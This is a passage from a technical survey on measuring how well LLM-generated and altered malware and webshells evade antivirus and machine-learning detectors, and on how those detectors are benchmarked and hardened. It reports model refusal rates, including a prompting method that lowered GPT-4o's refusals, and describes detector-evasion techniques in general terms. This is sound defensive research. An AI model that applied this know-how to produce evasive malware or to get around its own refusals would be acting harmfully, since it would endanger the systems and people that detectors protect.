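This produced 618 variants, of which 449 (72.7%) were flagged by a smaller share of VirusTotal's engines than the original. This is a much weaker result than evasion, because many engines still recognised the variants. The average share of engines raising an alert fell from 72.0% to 40.7% for the simplest program, and by about 10 to 15 percentage points for several larger ones. The 618 variants also provide much less evidence than 618 separate programs would, because each one usually keeps the functions already rewritten and rewrites one more.

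Results against machine-learning detectors were erratic. Two of the three classifiers flagged none of the ten original programs, so evasion of those classifiers could not be tested. The third flagged four. Across the 24 combinations of these four programs with six broad kinds of rewriting, the highest success rate was 91%, but in 15 combinations no variant evaded the classifier.

The researchers also ran a search-based generator called MalGuise against that classifier. It made one variant of each of the four programs, and three evaded detection. But for three of the four programs, a larger share of VirusTotal engines flagged MalGuise's variant than flagged the average rewritten variant. The sample is tiny, but it fits the AMG result, where feedback from one classifier helped against that classifier but not against commercial engines.

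To check whether each variant still behaved like the original program, the researchers recorded the calls both made to Windows functions. A variant passed if at least 96% of the original's call sequence appeared in it in the same order. Depending on the program, between 19.6% and 85.7% of the variants with reduced detection on VirusTotal passed. The lowest rate was for a ransomware component in which the model had rewritten several critical functions.

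The repairs took 13.67 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant. This is modest, but the person doing the work had expertise in generating adversarial malware. The repairs aimed only to make the code compile and did not restore lost behaviour, so the time per working variant that was flagged less often must have been higher.

### Refusals and the age of the models

Language models often refuse to write malicious code, so Ding reports a refusal rate alongside evasion and survival. Three open models refused between 80.3% and 92.7% of plain requests, and GPT-4o refused 13.1% of requests made with Hybrid Prompt. The model in *LLMalMorph* also refused often when it recognised malware.

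Refusals make models harder to compare. Ding calculates the evasion rate only from the samples a model produced, so a model that refuses most requests is judged on the few it accepted. A low number of usable samples may reflect a model's safeguards rather than its ability to write code, and readers can't tell which if the tester reports only evasion and survival.

The models are also old. Hybrid Prompt's results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, and RAWG's best results come from a version of Qwen 2.5. Ding's ShellForge, which trains a webshell generator and detectors against each other, was published in January 2026, but none of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026. The survival rates are probably the most outdated figures, because newer models make far fewer coding errors and can often fix the kind of compilation errors that took up the 13.67 hours in *LLMalMorph*.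 Changes in evasion rates are harder to guess, because antivirus companies have also been updating their products.

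## How to tell whether a generated sample is a valid test

A generated file can evade a detector because the generator broke the file. If a language model rewrites a webshell and drops the line that runs commands, the script is harmless and the detector is right to label it benign. If the model leaves out a bracket, PHP can't compile the script and none of it runs. Counting such files as evasions makes the detector look worse than it is and the generator look better than it is. Testers therefore need to know how many samples both evade the detector and still work, but the main studies of webshell generators don't report this number.

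### Evasion, survival and the share that does both

Let *E* be the evasion rate and *S* the survival rate, the share of generated samples that still perform their original malicious function. Let *J* be the share that both evade the detector and still perform that function. If a study reports only *E* and *S*, readers can narrow the range of possible values for *J* but can't determine its exact value.

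The samples that do both can't outnumber those that evade or those that work, so *J* is at most the smaller of *E* and *S*. For the lower limit, note that *E* + *S* counts the samples that do both twice. The share that do at least one of the two is therefore *E* + *S* − *J*. This can't exceed 1, so *J* is at least *E* + *S* − 1. Since *J* can't be negative either,

max(0, *E* + *S* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*E*, *S*).

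Ma and colleagues report *E* = 0.8861 and *S* = 0.5498 for the 1,091 webshells that GPT-4 produced with Hybrid Prompt, so about 967 of them evaded VirusTotal and about 600 worked. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlaps between these two groups.

| | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Works and evades | 476 (43.6%) | 600 (55.0%) |
| Works but is flagged | 124 | 0 |
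| Broken and evades | 491 | 367 |
| Broken and flagged | 0 | 124 |

*J* would be *E* × *S*, or 48.7%, if evasion and survival were independent, but there is no reason to assume this. A script that has lost its malicious code is both broken and harder to flag, which would push *J* towards the lower limit. But scanners also flag many broken scripts. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a plain request without Hybrid Prompt, VirusTotal flagged 68.8% of the output, and only 15.1% of the output worked. Even if VirusTotal flagged every working script, 53.7% of the output was both flagged and broken.

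*J* measures how many usable samples a generator yields. Dividing *J* by *S* gives the evasion rate among working samples, which a tester should use to judge the detector.

| Samples | Evade and work (*J*) | Evasion rate among working samples (*J*/*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Prompt, GPT-4 | 43.6% to 55.0% | 79% to 100% |
| Hybrid Prompt, GPT-3.5 | 15.6% to 40.9% | 38% to 100% |
| Hybrid Prompt, Code Llama | 0% to 30.2% | 0% to 100% |
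| RAWG, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 36.6% to 50.9% | 72% to 100% |
| CWSOGG | 23.3% | 23% |
| Collection before rewriting | 12.3% | 12% |

At least 43.6% of the samples from GPT-4 with Hybrid Prompt were usable, compared with 23.3% of those from CWSOGG, the generator that uses a genetic algorithm. The CWSOGG figure assumes a survival rate of 100%, but Ma and colleagues describe no test of that rate. If some CWSOGG samples were broken, its usable share would be even lower, so GPT-4 would still be ahead.

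It is unclear whether the other two models did better than CWSOGG. Code Llama's evasion rate is almost three times CWSOGG's, but Code Llama may have produced a smaller share of usable samples, or even none. GPT-4 clearly did better than Code Llama. The lower limit of GPT-4's range is only 2.7 points above the upper limit of GPT-3.5's, and with 1,091 samples per model, that gap could be chance. The ranges for GPT-4 and RAWG, the generator that Ding trained with reinforcement learning, overlap too much to rank the two.

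An evasion rate alone is not enough to tell how many samples are valid tests. Ding reports that 93.9% of the output from ShellForge, a later system that trains a generator and detectors against each other, evaded VirusTotal, but gives no survival rate. *J*, the share of samples that both evade and survive, could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 93.9%. If ShellForge's survival rate matched RAWG's 50.9%, *J* would be between 44.8% and 50.9%.

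Researchers could remove this uncertainty by publishing the four counts in the first table, which they already have if they scanned and ran every sample.

### Checking that a sample still works

Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour relative to a chosen set of tests, so a study that reports a survival rate should describe the tests it used.

Ma and colleagues set up a deliberately vulnerable practice server in a virtual environment, uploaded webshells to it and used them to control the server remotely. This is a good test because it checks what an attacker would want from the file. However, a large webshell may offer a file browser, a database client and a command line, and a rewrite can break one of these without affecting the others. A single pass-or-fail result doesn't show this partial damage, so a tester could report how many of the original's functions still work.

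The test itself also needs checking. The original webshell should pass, though old samples may fail because later versions of PHP have removed functions that some of them use. A copy with its malicious code removed should fail. If it passes, the test probably checks only that the script loads.

Compiled malware is easier to test when its effect is easy to see. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues made 120 obfuscated versions of known ransomware and ran each one by hand in a virtual machine. They chose ransomware partly because anyone can confirm that it has encrypted the files and displayed a ransom note.

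*LLMalMorph* automates the check by measuring the share of the original's Windows calls that each variant makes in the same order. If the original calls A, B, C, D and E, and the variant calls A, X, B, C and E, the longest shared sequence is A, B, C, E, and the score is 4/5. Extra calls such as X do not lower the score.

The researchers chose their 96% pass mark after examining variants in a second isolated environment, where those with lower scores often behaved differently from the original. But the score weights all calls equally. A variant of a program that makes 1,000 calls could lose 40 and still pass, even if the harm depended on one of those 40.

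Some testers choose starting samples that are less likely to break when modified. Ponte and colleagues used 5,000 unpacked programs, whose code no tool had compressed or encrypted, because changes are more likely to corrupt packed files. This probably increases the share of files that still work after modification but doesn't measure it, and the results may not apply to packed malware.

### VirusTotal as a measuring instrument

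All the webshell evasion rates above come from VirusTotal. As *Maat* (2020) points out, VirusTotal does not combine its engines' verdicts into a single label, so the tester has to decide how many engines must flag a file for it to count as detected. In a survey of 115 papers, Zhu and colleagues found that 50 used a threshold of one engine, nine used two to four, 15 used a fixed number of five or more, and four required at least half of the engines.

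Evasion is easier when more engines must flag a sample for it to count as detected. Suppose five samples receive 0, 3, 8, 12 and 20 votes. The evasion rate is 20% if the detection threshold is one vote, 40% if it is five, and 80% if it is 13. Ma and colleagues set their threshold at 13 votes from 58 engines or groups of related engines. GPT-4's evasion rate of 88.61% is therefore the share of samples with fewer than 13 votes, and any of those samples may have received up to 12. Ding's definition of the evasion rate includes no vote threshold, which is another reason not to rank RAWG against Hybrid Prompt.

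Ma and colleagues based their threshold of 13 on the advice of Zhu and colleagues, who found that thresholds below 15 balance precision and recall well when labelling Windows programs. But Zhu and colleagues warn against small thresholds for obfuscated files, because when the benign files were obfuscated, it was hard to get precision above 90% without losing half of the recall. Generated webshells are often heavily obfuscated, and engines may treat PHP scripts differently from Windows programs, so 13 may not be a good threshold for generated webshells.

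The engines' verdicts are also not independent. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts were very similar over time, including one group of at least five. If 16 engines flag a webshell and a rewrite gets past the technology that five of them share, the count drops to 11 and the sample becomes "evasive", although in effect only one detector has changed its verdict. Ma and colleagues tried to correct for this by grouping some engines, which is how they arrived at 58.

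#### Verdicts change over time

Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 Windows files every day for more than a year. More than half of the verdict changes reversed the next day. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but about 15% occurred with no change in its version or update date. The researchers recommend scanning each file on three consecutive days to identify short-lived changes, and Ma and colleagues did so in February 2024. A moderate vote threshold also helps, because one engine's change seldom alters the overall result. Of the 115 papers in the survey, 104 used only one scan.

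Longer-term changes matter more for evasion. Joyce and colleagues' challenge set for EMBER2024 consists of 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first, but that each had at least five detections after a later scan. With a threshold of five votes, their evasion rate would have been 100% on the first day and 0% after the later scan. Changes from malicious to benign may be rarer. *LAMDA* (2025), a multi-year study of Android malware, lists 44,383 malicious samples for 2013, of which only 24 now count as benign. VirusTotal's set of engines also changes, so *Maat* considers any fixed vote threshold unsustainable.

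Uploading samples to VirusTotal can change the results of later tests. VirusTotal forwards malware to the antivirus companies that missed it and, according to its *How it works*, may also share submitted files with paying customers. If researchers test a generator in March, antivirus companies may already have updated their engines using similar samples uploaded in January. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a service that keeps files confidential, but the service returns no antivirus verdicts, so it can't measure evasion.

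Ding's RAWG study reports an evasion rate of 0.232 for CWSOGG, which matches the figure from Ma and colleagues truncated to three decimal places. Ding may have reused the older number instead of scanning the samples again. If so, the rates for RAWG and CWSOGG come from scans by engines from different periods.

#### The engines are not the products that customers run

VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* says that using the service to test antivirus products is "a bad idea". Its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of desktop products. Some are designed for the edge of a network, where companies can use more aggressive settings because false alarms are less visible. VirusTotal also says that vendors often adjust their engines for the service, such as by including test versions of new signatures.

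Zhu and colleagues compared the desktop versions of 36 engines with their VirusTotal versions. All 36 pairs disagreed on some files. On the two sets of obfuscated ransomware, the average disagreement rates were 25.4% and 29.2%. The VirusTotal version had higher recall for 25 engines, while the desktop version had higher precision for 26. These tests ran offline, and the gap narrowed when the researchers allowed an internet connection.

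An evasion rate on VirusTotal could therefore underestimate or overestimate evasion of real products. A desktop product with less aggressive settings may miss a file that its VirusTotal version flags, but it may also block a file that the VirusTotal version missed once that file starts to run. The 2019 measurements covered Windows programs, so they may not apply to webshells, which run on servers where an administrator may use a different kind of scanner.

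VirusTotal is more useful for comparing sets of samples than for comparing products. If a tester scans the output of two generators on the same days with the same threshold, the same engines evaluate both sets. A large difference in their detection rates is then informative, even though neither rate predicts how a particular product would perform.

### A checklist for evaluating generated samples

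1. Run every sample in an isolated environment, and report the share that both evades and works. Isolation keeps working malware away from real systems. Resetting the environment after each run also matters, because files left behind by one sample could make the next appear to work.

2. Scan the unmodified samples with the same detector on the same days. A program that returned its input unchanged would have an evasion rate of 12.3% on the collection of Ma and colleagues, and 100% against the two classifiers in *LLMalMorph* that missed every original program. It is better still to start only with files that the detector flags.

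3. Include a random baseline that uses the same kinds of change and the same number of attempts. Without one, a reader might have credited the gym-malware agent's success to learning, although random choice did almost as well. The plain request that Ma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 is not an equivalent baseline. It didn't lead the model through the same series of rewriting steps, so comparing it with Hybrid Prompt can't separate good choices from the sheer amount of rewriting.

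4. Remove duplicates before calculating any rate, because a generator may find one trick and repeat it. Suppose that 60 of 100 samples are near-copies of one evasive file, and 10 of the other 40 also evade. The evasion rate is 70%, but with the copies counted once it is 11 out of 41, or 27%. Exact hashes would miss near-copies, so a tester needs a looser comparison, such as fuzzy hashes for programs or syntax trees for scripts.

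5. Fix the detector's false positive rate before generating samples, and report it. *LLMalMorph* used thresholds that wrongly flag 0.1% of benign files, a tenth of the rate that Ponte and colleagues use. The same detector is easier to evade at the stricter setting, so the two sets of evasion rates are not comparable. VirusTotal has no such setting. A tester can estimate its false positive rate by scanning harmless scripts, including obfuscated ones, and applying the same vote threshold.

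6. Set a query budget and give every generator the same one. If each random variant has a 1% chance of evading, independently of the others, a generator that can try 50 variants per file will succeed on 39% of files, and one that can try 500 will succeed on 99%. The second generator is no better at choosing changes. Ponte and colleagues allow at most 500 queries per attack, with ten variants in each round.

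7. Test the samples on detectors that played no part in generating them, because a generator may learn the quirks of the detector that guided it. Ponte and colleagues save every sample, including those that failed against their original target, and test them all on the other detectors. Keeping the failures avoids judging transfer only on the most successful samples. The extra detectors should come from different developers and represent files in different ways, because detectors with the same features or training data may share the same blind spots.

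## What robustness tests show about Windows malware detectors

For *EXE-Bench*, released in July 2026, Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows detectors on the same programs and scored each one for accuracy, stability over time, robustness to altered malware, and speed. This shared setup removed many of the differences that make evasion rates hard to compare.

### How EXE-Bench scores a detector

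The collection holds 749,986 programs from 2017 or earlier. Ponte and colleagues used 80% of them for training and split the rest evenly between tuning and testing. One detector is a set of decision trees trained on EMBER features. Five are neural networks that work directly on a program's bytes, including MalConv and a network that treats the bytes as a greyscale image. The other 24 are "certifiable" variants of four of these networks, designed so that one can sometimes prove that an attacker's small changes to a program won't alter the verdict.

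The accuracy score is F1 on the test programs. For the stability score, the researchers sorted newer programs, dated from January 2019 to April 2022, into ten periods and averaged the F1 scores, weighting each period by its number of programs. The last period has 18,864 of the 43,504 programs, so it gets 43% of the weight. The dates come from timestamps inside the programs, which malware authors can forge.

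The robustness score starts from the attacker's budget ε, the permitted number of changed bytes. The detection rate of detector *f* at that budget is

*DR*<sub>ε</sub>(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*f*(*x*′) = 1 and *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε],

where *D* is the set of altered programs made with that budget, *x* is an original program and *x*′ is its altered version. The term after the sum sign equals 1 if the detector flags *x*′ and the distance *d* between the two versions is at most ε. Otherwise it equals 0. The distance is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the other.

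Plotting the detection rate against the budget gives a curve, and the robustness score is the area under it:

*R*(*f*) = ∫ *DR*<sub>ε</sub>(*f*) *d*ε.

Dividing the area by the largest budget keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose the largest budget is 5 megabytes, and a detector catches 90% of altered programs at budgets up to 1 megabyte and 50% at larger ones. Its score is (1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.58.

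A detector can have a large area under the curve and still be weak against small changes. With the same largest budget, a detector that missed every program at budgets below 4 kilobytes and caught 90% at all larger ones would score about 0.90, because 4 kilobytes is less than 0.1% of the range. Attackers could evade it very easily. When choosing a detector, it is therefore worth checking the detection rate at small budgets, at the left-hand end of the curve, as well as the score.

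The speed score is *I*(*f*) = *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, where *t* is the average number of seconds the detector takes per file on an ordinary processor. The overall score is the plain average of all four scores.

### Accurate detectors that fail on altered files

The table shows six of the 30 detectors. BBDnn and NGramConv are neural networks that read raw bytes, and the last row shows one of BBDnn's certifiable variants.

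| Detector | Accuracy | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Image network | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnnRsDel | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

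All six detectors look excellent on accuracy alone. MalConv matches the decision trees on F1, but its robustness score is 0.18, compared with 0.80 for the trees. The image network failed even against the weakest attacks. Ponte and colleagues point out that arranging a file's bytes in rows of pixels puts unrelated bytes next to each other, so treating the file as an image doesn't help the network, while a block of added content disrupts it.

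The researchers conclude that features designed by experts still work better than features a network learns from raw bytes. However, the benchmark has only one feature-based detector, and BBDnn came very close to it. BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so much of the content the attacks add is never read and cannot change the file's classification. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised BBDnn's robustness score. BBDnn also cannot detect malicious code beyond the first 100 kilobytes, a weakness that these attacks did not test.

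Every detector performed worse on newer programs. Even the decision trees fell from an F1 of 0.99 on programs of the same age as the training data to an average of 0.78 on those from 2019 to 2022. The F1 of the six most stable detectors rose and fell from one period to the next rather than declining steadily, possibly because some periods have few programs or because some timestamps are wrong.

The certifiable variants of BBDnn had robustness scores between 0.45 and 0.62, all lower than BBDnn's 0.79. Their true scores may be lower still, because the researchers tested them only with samples made against other detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power.

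### Why speed changes the ranking

Leaving speed out of the average raises BBDnnRsDel from 22nd place to 4th, but leaving out stability moves no detector more than six places.

Speed has this effect because its scores are so far apart. Eight of the 30 detectors score below 0.2 on speed, and the other 22 score at least 0.65. Accuracy hardly separates the detectors, since 26 of them score above 0.9. The eight slow detectors are certifiable variants that analyse many randomly altered copies of each file before classifying it. BBDnnRsDel's speed score is 0.93 below BBDnn's, which lowers its overall score by 0.23, more than the gap between second and thirteenth place.

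The size of the penalty also depends on the unit of time. BBDnnRsDel's score of 0.05 corresponds to about three seconds per file. If the formula used minutes, the same detector would score 0.95 and speed would barely affect the ranking. Ponte and colleagues tried a different formula, 1/(1 + *t*), and found no meaningful change, but that formula also uses seconds.

Whether three seconds is too slow depends on the job. Scanning 50,000 files would take BBDnnRsDel about 42 hours and the decision trees about two, but many users would accept a three-second delay for a single download. Readers can set their own weights on the researchers' online dashboard.

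The ranking may not hold for newer detectors. The training data is old, and the 5,000 programs that the researchers altered come from the same collection, which favours the detectors because they were trained on programs from that period. All the attacks were black-box, so the scores do not measure worst-case robustness. The benchmark also leaves out detectors that run the program, and detectors hardened by adversarial training, which the researchers considered too resource-intensive to include.

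### How EMBER can score 0.80 and still miss 98% of altered files

The robustness score of the decision trees seems to conflict with the results for AdvMal-TF, a dataset of altered files that Košťál and Jureček released in May 2026. It has 44,347 files labelled by family and 33,596 labelled by type. The 2018 version of EMBER, also a set of decision trees, had flagged 18,750 of the originals in the family set and 25,204 in the type set. After alteration, 18,441 (98.35%) and 23,239 (92.20%) of these evaded it.

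Much of the difference comes from how Košťál and Jureček built the dataset. Their generators produced 106,394 candidates for the family-labelled part alone, and they usually kept only the version of each file with the lowest EMBER score, so the results are close to the best any generator could do on each file. If six independent attempts each had a 40% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 95% of files. EXE-Bench instead measures detection across many altered programs, including failed attempts and samples made against other detectors.

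Košťál and Jureček also used a different threshold, meant to wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of benign files, which makes a detector easier to evade than the 1% Ponte and colleagues allowed. The score of 0.80 is therefore closer to an average over attacks, and 98.35% to what a determined attacker with several tools could achieve against the same kind of model.

EMBER also detected only 42.1% of the family-labelled malware files before they were altered, while EMBER2024 detected 97.6%. Some of that gap may come from the strict threshold, which Košťál and Jureček took from figures for EMBER's 2017 version and did not recalibrate. EMBER2024 also trained on much newer files and may have seen some of the same malware.

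EMBER misses 92.5% of the finished family-labelled files, but it had already missed about 58% of the originals, so the alterations don't account for all of the misses. In 3,001 cases, EMBER flagged the altered file after missing the original. All but one of these files came from a single generator that was not aimed at EMBER. The dataset records each file's scores, so researchers who want only successful evasions can filter out the rest.

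Most of the leading antivirus engines resisted the altered files, but the selection method probably makes them look somewhat stronger than they are. Given two versions of a file, the researchers would normally have kept the one with the lower EMBER score, even if the other evaded an antivirus engine. They suggest this is why detection by ten leading products fell less in the type-labelled part than in the family-labelled part.

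Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still ran, so the share that both evades EMBER and runs is unknown. They also used the files in an experiment on mislabelled training data.

### Malware that every antivirus engine missed

Generated samples may not resemble the malware that gets past defences in practice. The EMBER2024 challenge set instead contains 6,315 malicious files that no researcher had altered and that evaded every engine on VirusTotal when they first appeared. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with the 303,000 benign files from their ordinary test set and scored them all with a classifier trained on EMBER2024.

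One of their measures is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0% to 100%. The area was 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 on the challenge set.

Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of malware in the challenge test rather than from evasive malware. About 2% of the files in the challenge test are malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test set. Joyce and colleagues report a recall of 94.48% on the ordinary test set at a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a precision of 99%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision in the challenge test would be 66%.

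A second measure, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on the mix of files. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, so the classifier ranked such a pair wrongly 4.6% of the time instead of 0.3%. The challenge files are clearly harder to classify, but the fall in the first measure exaggerates the difference.

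Joyce and colleagues also trained separate classifiers for each file format. The table gives their results on the Windows files in the challenge set.

| Windows format | Challenge files | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit programs | 814 | 0.4651 | 0.9503 |
| 32-bit programs | 3,225 | 0.6646 | 0.9689 |
| .NET programs | 805 | 0.8539 | 0.9865 |

The order is the same on both measures, so the different mixes of malicious and benign files cannot fully explain why 64-bit malware was hardest to detect.

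New malware families were less of a problem than the challenge files. In a test with 2,709 files from families absent from the training data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.8992, even though malicious files made up less than 1% of the test. The challenge files must therefore be difficult for some reason besides unfamiliarity.

These results do not show that the classifier would have beaten the antivirus engines. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks of the collection, including the year used for training, and Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies only within the same week. The classifier may therefore have been trained on later relatives of a file that the engines had to classify on its first day. Joyce and colleagues also give no recall at a fixed false positive rate for the challenge set, so an administrator cannot tell how many of these files the classifier would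 catch in use.

### Detectors made of several components

Antivirus companies usually combine several methods in one product and disclose few details. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open system that also combines several methods and tested it in 37 configurations (*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, 2026).

The detector first checks a file against 236 signatures and a list of known harmless programs. If the file matches neither, decision trees trained on EMBER features estimate the probability *p* that it is malicious. The final stage runs the program in an emulator, software that imitates a Windows computer, and a neural network classifies the recorded behaviour. Checking signatures takes hundredths of a second, extracting the features about a quarter of a second, and emulation about eight seconds.

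In the standard configuration, the emulator runs every file that the first two stages do not flag and that is not on the harmless list. These files include most benign programs, so the average time is at least four seconds per file. The faster configurations label a file benign if *p* ≤ δ and malicious if *p* ≥ 1 − δ, and emulate only the files in between. The researchers tried 12 values of δ with each of three ways of training the stages, which gives 36 configurations besides the standard one.

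The shortcut does little harm to accuracy on ordinary files. The configuration that trained fastest used the largest δ, about 0.037, and still caught roughly 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. It did much worse on altered malware. If an attacker gets a file past the signatures and pushes its *p* below 3.7%, the emulator never runs it. The final stage was also weak in this configuration because it had trained on 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

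The standard configuration was the most robust overall. A moderate δ was a reasonable compromise, because even when all stages used reduced training data, average detection of altered malware fell by less than 10% compared with the standard configuration.

#### What the attacker knows

Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malware samples under four assumptions about what the attacker knew. The attacker knew nothing about the system's components, knew only the signatures, knew only the decision trees, or knew both. An attack counted as successful if any altered version of a sample got past the whole system.

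In the standard configuration, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attackers did not know them and about 25% when they did. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) had already explained why signatures can catch modified files, which they are supposed to miss. The generator adds content to a program but leaves the original malicious patterns in place, so a signature that matched before still matches. The added content can also match a signature by accident. In one case, a signature included a condition that prevented a false alarm on a particular benign program. When the generator copied only fragments of that program into malware, the condition no longer applied and the signature matched. Beyond a certain point, adding more benign content therefore made the malware easier to catch.

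Adding content to a file can help the defender, but *SLIFER* (2024), a study of a similar system, found that this could also prevent a signature match, because some signatures apply only to files within certain size limits.

Signatures also cause false alarms that a defender cannot reduce by moving a threshold. In the 2025 experiments, the rules wrongly flagged 0.96% of benign files in one test set and 0.89% in another, leaving almost none of a 1% false-alarm allowance for the learned model. For the 2026 system, the researchers discarded every rule that had raised a false alarm on the training data. The remaining 236 rules correctly classified about 13% of the ordinary test files and made very few errors.

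The 75% figure depends on the defender keeping the signatures secret. In the experiment, the signatures came from public collections, and antivirus companies often store theirs on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract them. The figure also depends on the generators adding content without removing any. A method that changed the malicious patterns would probably get past more signatures.

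Altered files slowed the system down even when it detected them. They were often larger, which slowed feature extraction, and those that got past the first two stages triggered the computationally intensive emulation. The researchers plan to study whether attackers could use this to overload a scanner.

The experiment probably overstates the system's robustness. The researchers made samples to evade the early stages or a substitute model, then tested them on the full system, because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long. An attacker with more time could optimise against the whole system. None of the attacks tried to change how a program behaves in the emulator, so the experiment didn't test the final stage against attacks designed for it.

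### What academic detectors reveal about deployed products

Researchers can control an academic detector's training data, set its false positive rate and look inside the model to see why a change worked, which makes academic detectors good for comparing designs. For example, MalConv is accurate on ordinary files but fragile on altered ones, and this finding does not depend on any company's settings.

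An evasion rate against an academic detector is a poor estimate of the rate against a product. Most leading engines caught the files in AdvMal-TF that EMBER missed. But catching these files does not prove that a product is robust, because the generators had mostly learned from other detectors and the engines on VirusTotal can differ from the products that customers run. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, found that two generic academic methods evaded 11 antivirus products 9.43% and 20.87% of the time on average, while a method tailored to each product reached 83.78%. A vendor that tested its product only with generic samples could badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who studies that product.

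A flaw in a single learned model can matter in a large system. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) worked with the operator of a large email service to test one learned component of its malware scanning. With full access to the model, they could make it misclassify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes while keeping each file's format valid. Most of their measurements concern this component alone, but they also sent a malicious file through the complete scanning system to an account they controlled. Other safeguards still applied, so this worked only under certain conditions.

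The operator then deployed a fix. Against the new version, a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The earlier result assumed an attacker with the exact model, while this attacker had to rely on substitutes, which makes a large difference by itself. When Nasr and colleagues only retrained the model from a different random starting point, samples made against one substitute succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. Attackers could recover much of the lost success rate by training more substitutes, so the operator could not rely on secrecy alone.

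The researchers could separate these effects because they could test the component directly. Someone who tests a finished product from outside usually sees only its verdict, so they cannot tell whether a signature, a learned model or a behavioural check produced it.

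## Training detectors on generated samples

Adversarial training adds adversarial samples, with their correct labels, to a detector's training data. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the main defence against adversarial samples that researchers have not eventually broken. Its results on malware are mixed and depend heavily on which samples the defender generates. EXE-Bench does not cover adversarial training.

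### The min-max formula

Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that minimise a detector's average loss, a measure of its errors. Adversarial training also searches for the most damaging change to each example:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

Here *x* is a file's feature vector, *y* its correct label, *h*<sub>θ</sub> the detector with parameters θ, *L* the loss, and δ a change to *x* no larger than ε. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimize that maximum.

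Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.95 and gives three altered versions scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the loss is −ln(score), the original contributes 0.05 and the third altered version contributes 1.61, so training concentrates on that version. An update might change the three scores to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, which reduces the highest loss to 0.69. The search for altered versions then starts again, because a different change may now produce the highest loss.

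In practice, a generator seldom finds the true maximum. If its search is weak, the detector never trains on the worst changes, and a test that uses the same search won't reveal the problem. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found this weakness in Android detectors with binary features. Gradient methods produce fractions, which must be rounded to zero or one, and the rounding can undo the attack. Against a hybrid defence called PAD-SMA, one established attack succeeded 8.25% of the time with an older rounding method and 36.82% with a better one.

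In earlier tests, PAD-SMA had kept the success rates of 15 attacks below 16.55%. A new attack designed for binary features succeeded 94.56% of the time when it could change any number of features. Two adversarially trained detectors resisted small changes fairly well, but the same attack evaded them 99.45% and 96.62% of the time when the number of changes was unlimited. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attack full access to each detector and altered only feature vectors, so a real attacker would probably do worse. Still, the results show that PAD-SMA was much weaker than the earlier tests had suggested.

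### Why impossible changes make poor training data

The limit ε does not rule out feature vectors that no real file can have. In the earlier example, where the detector scores a file 3*a* + *b* − 2*c*, adding a unit of *c* to the malicious file (1, 1, 0) also raises *b* by 1. A search in feature space may choose (1, 1, 2), which no altered version of this file can have. A flexible detector trained on it could learn to flag that vector and still miss (1, 4, 3), which belongs to a real file that evades detection. The training would use some of the model's capacity without stopping an attack.

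Impossible changes can also make the detector worse. If *a* counts the instructions that do the damage, lowering it to 0 gives (0, 1, 0), which may be the vector of a benign program. Adversarial training would label this vector malicious, and a detector that learned the label would then raise false alarms on such programs.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, provide some evidence of this drawback. They studied a Windows detector that reads a program as an image and adapts to drift, the gradual change in malware, by training on 500 recent files each month. They trained it further on either images with slight changes to every pixel, which would break almost any real program, or samples from MalGuise, which alters real programs. The table averages results over five monthly tests and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

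| Extra training on | Evasion by large pixel changes | Evasion by MalGuise | Ordinary malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Large pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Recent malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Recent and older malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

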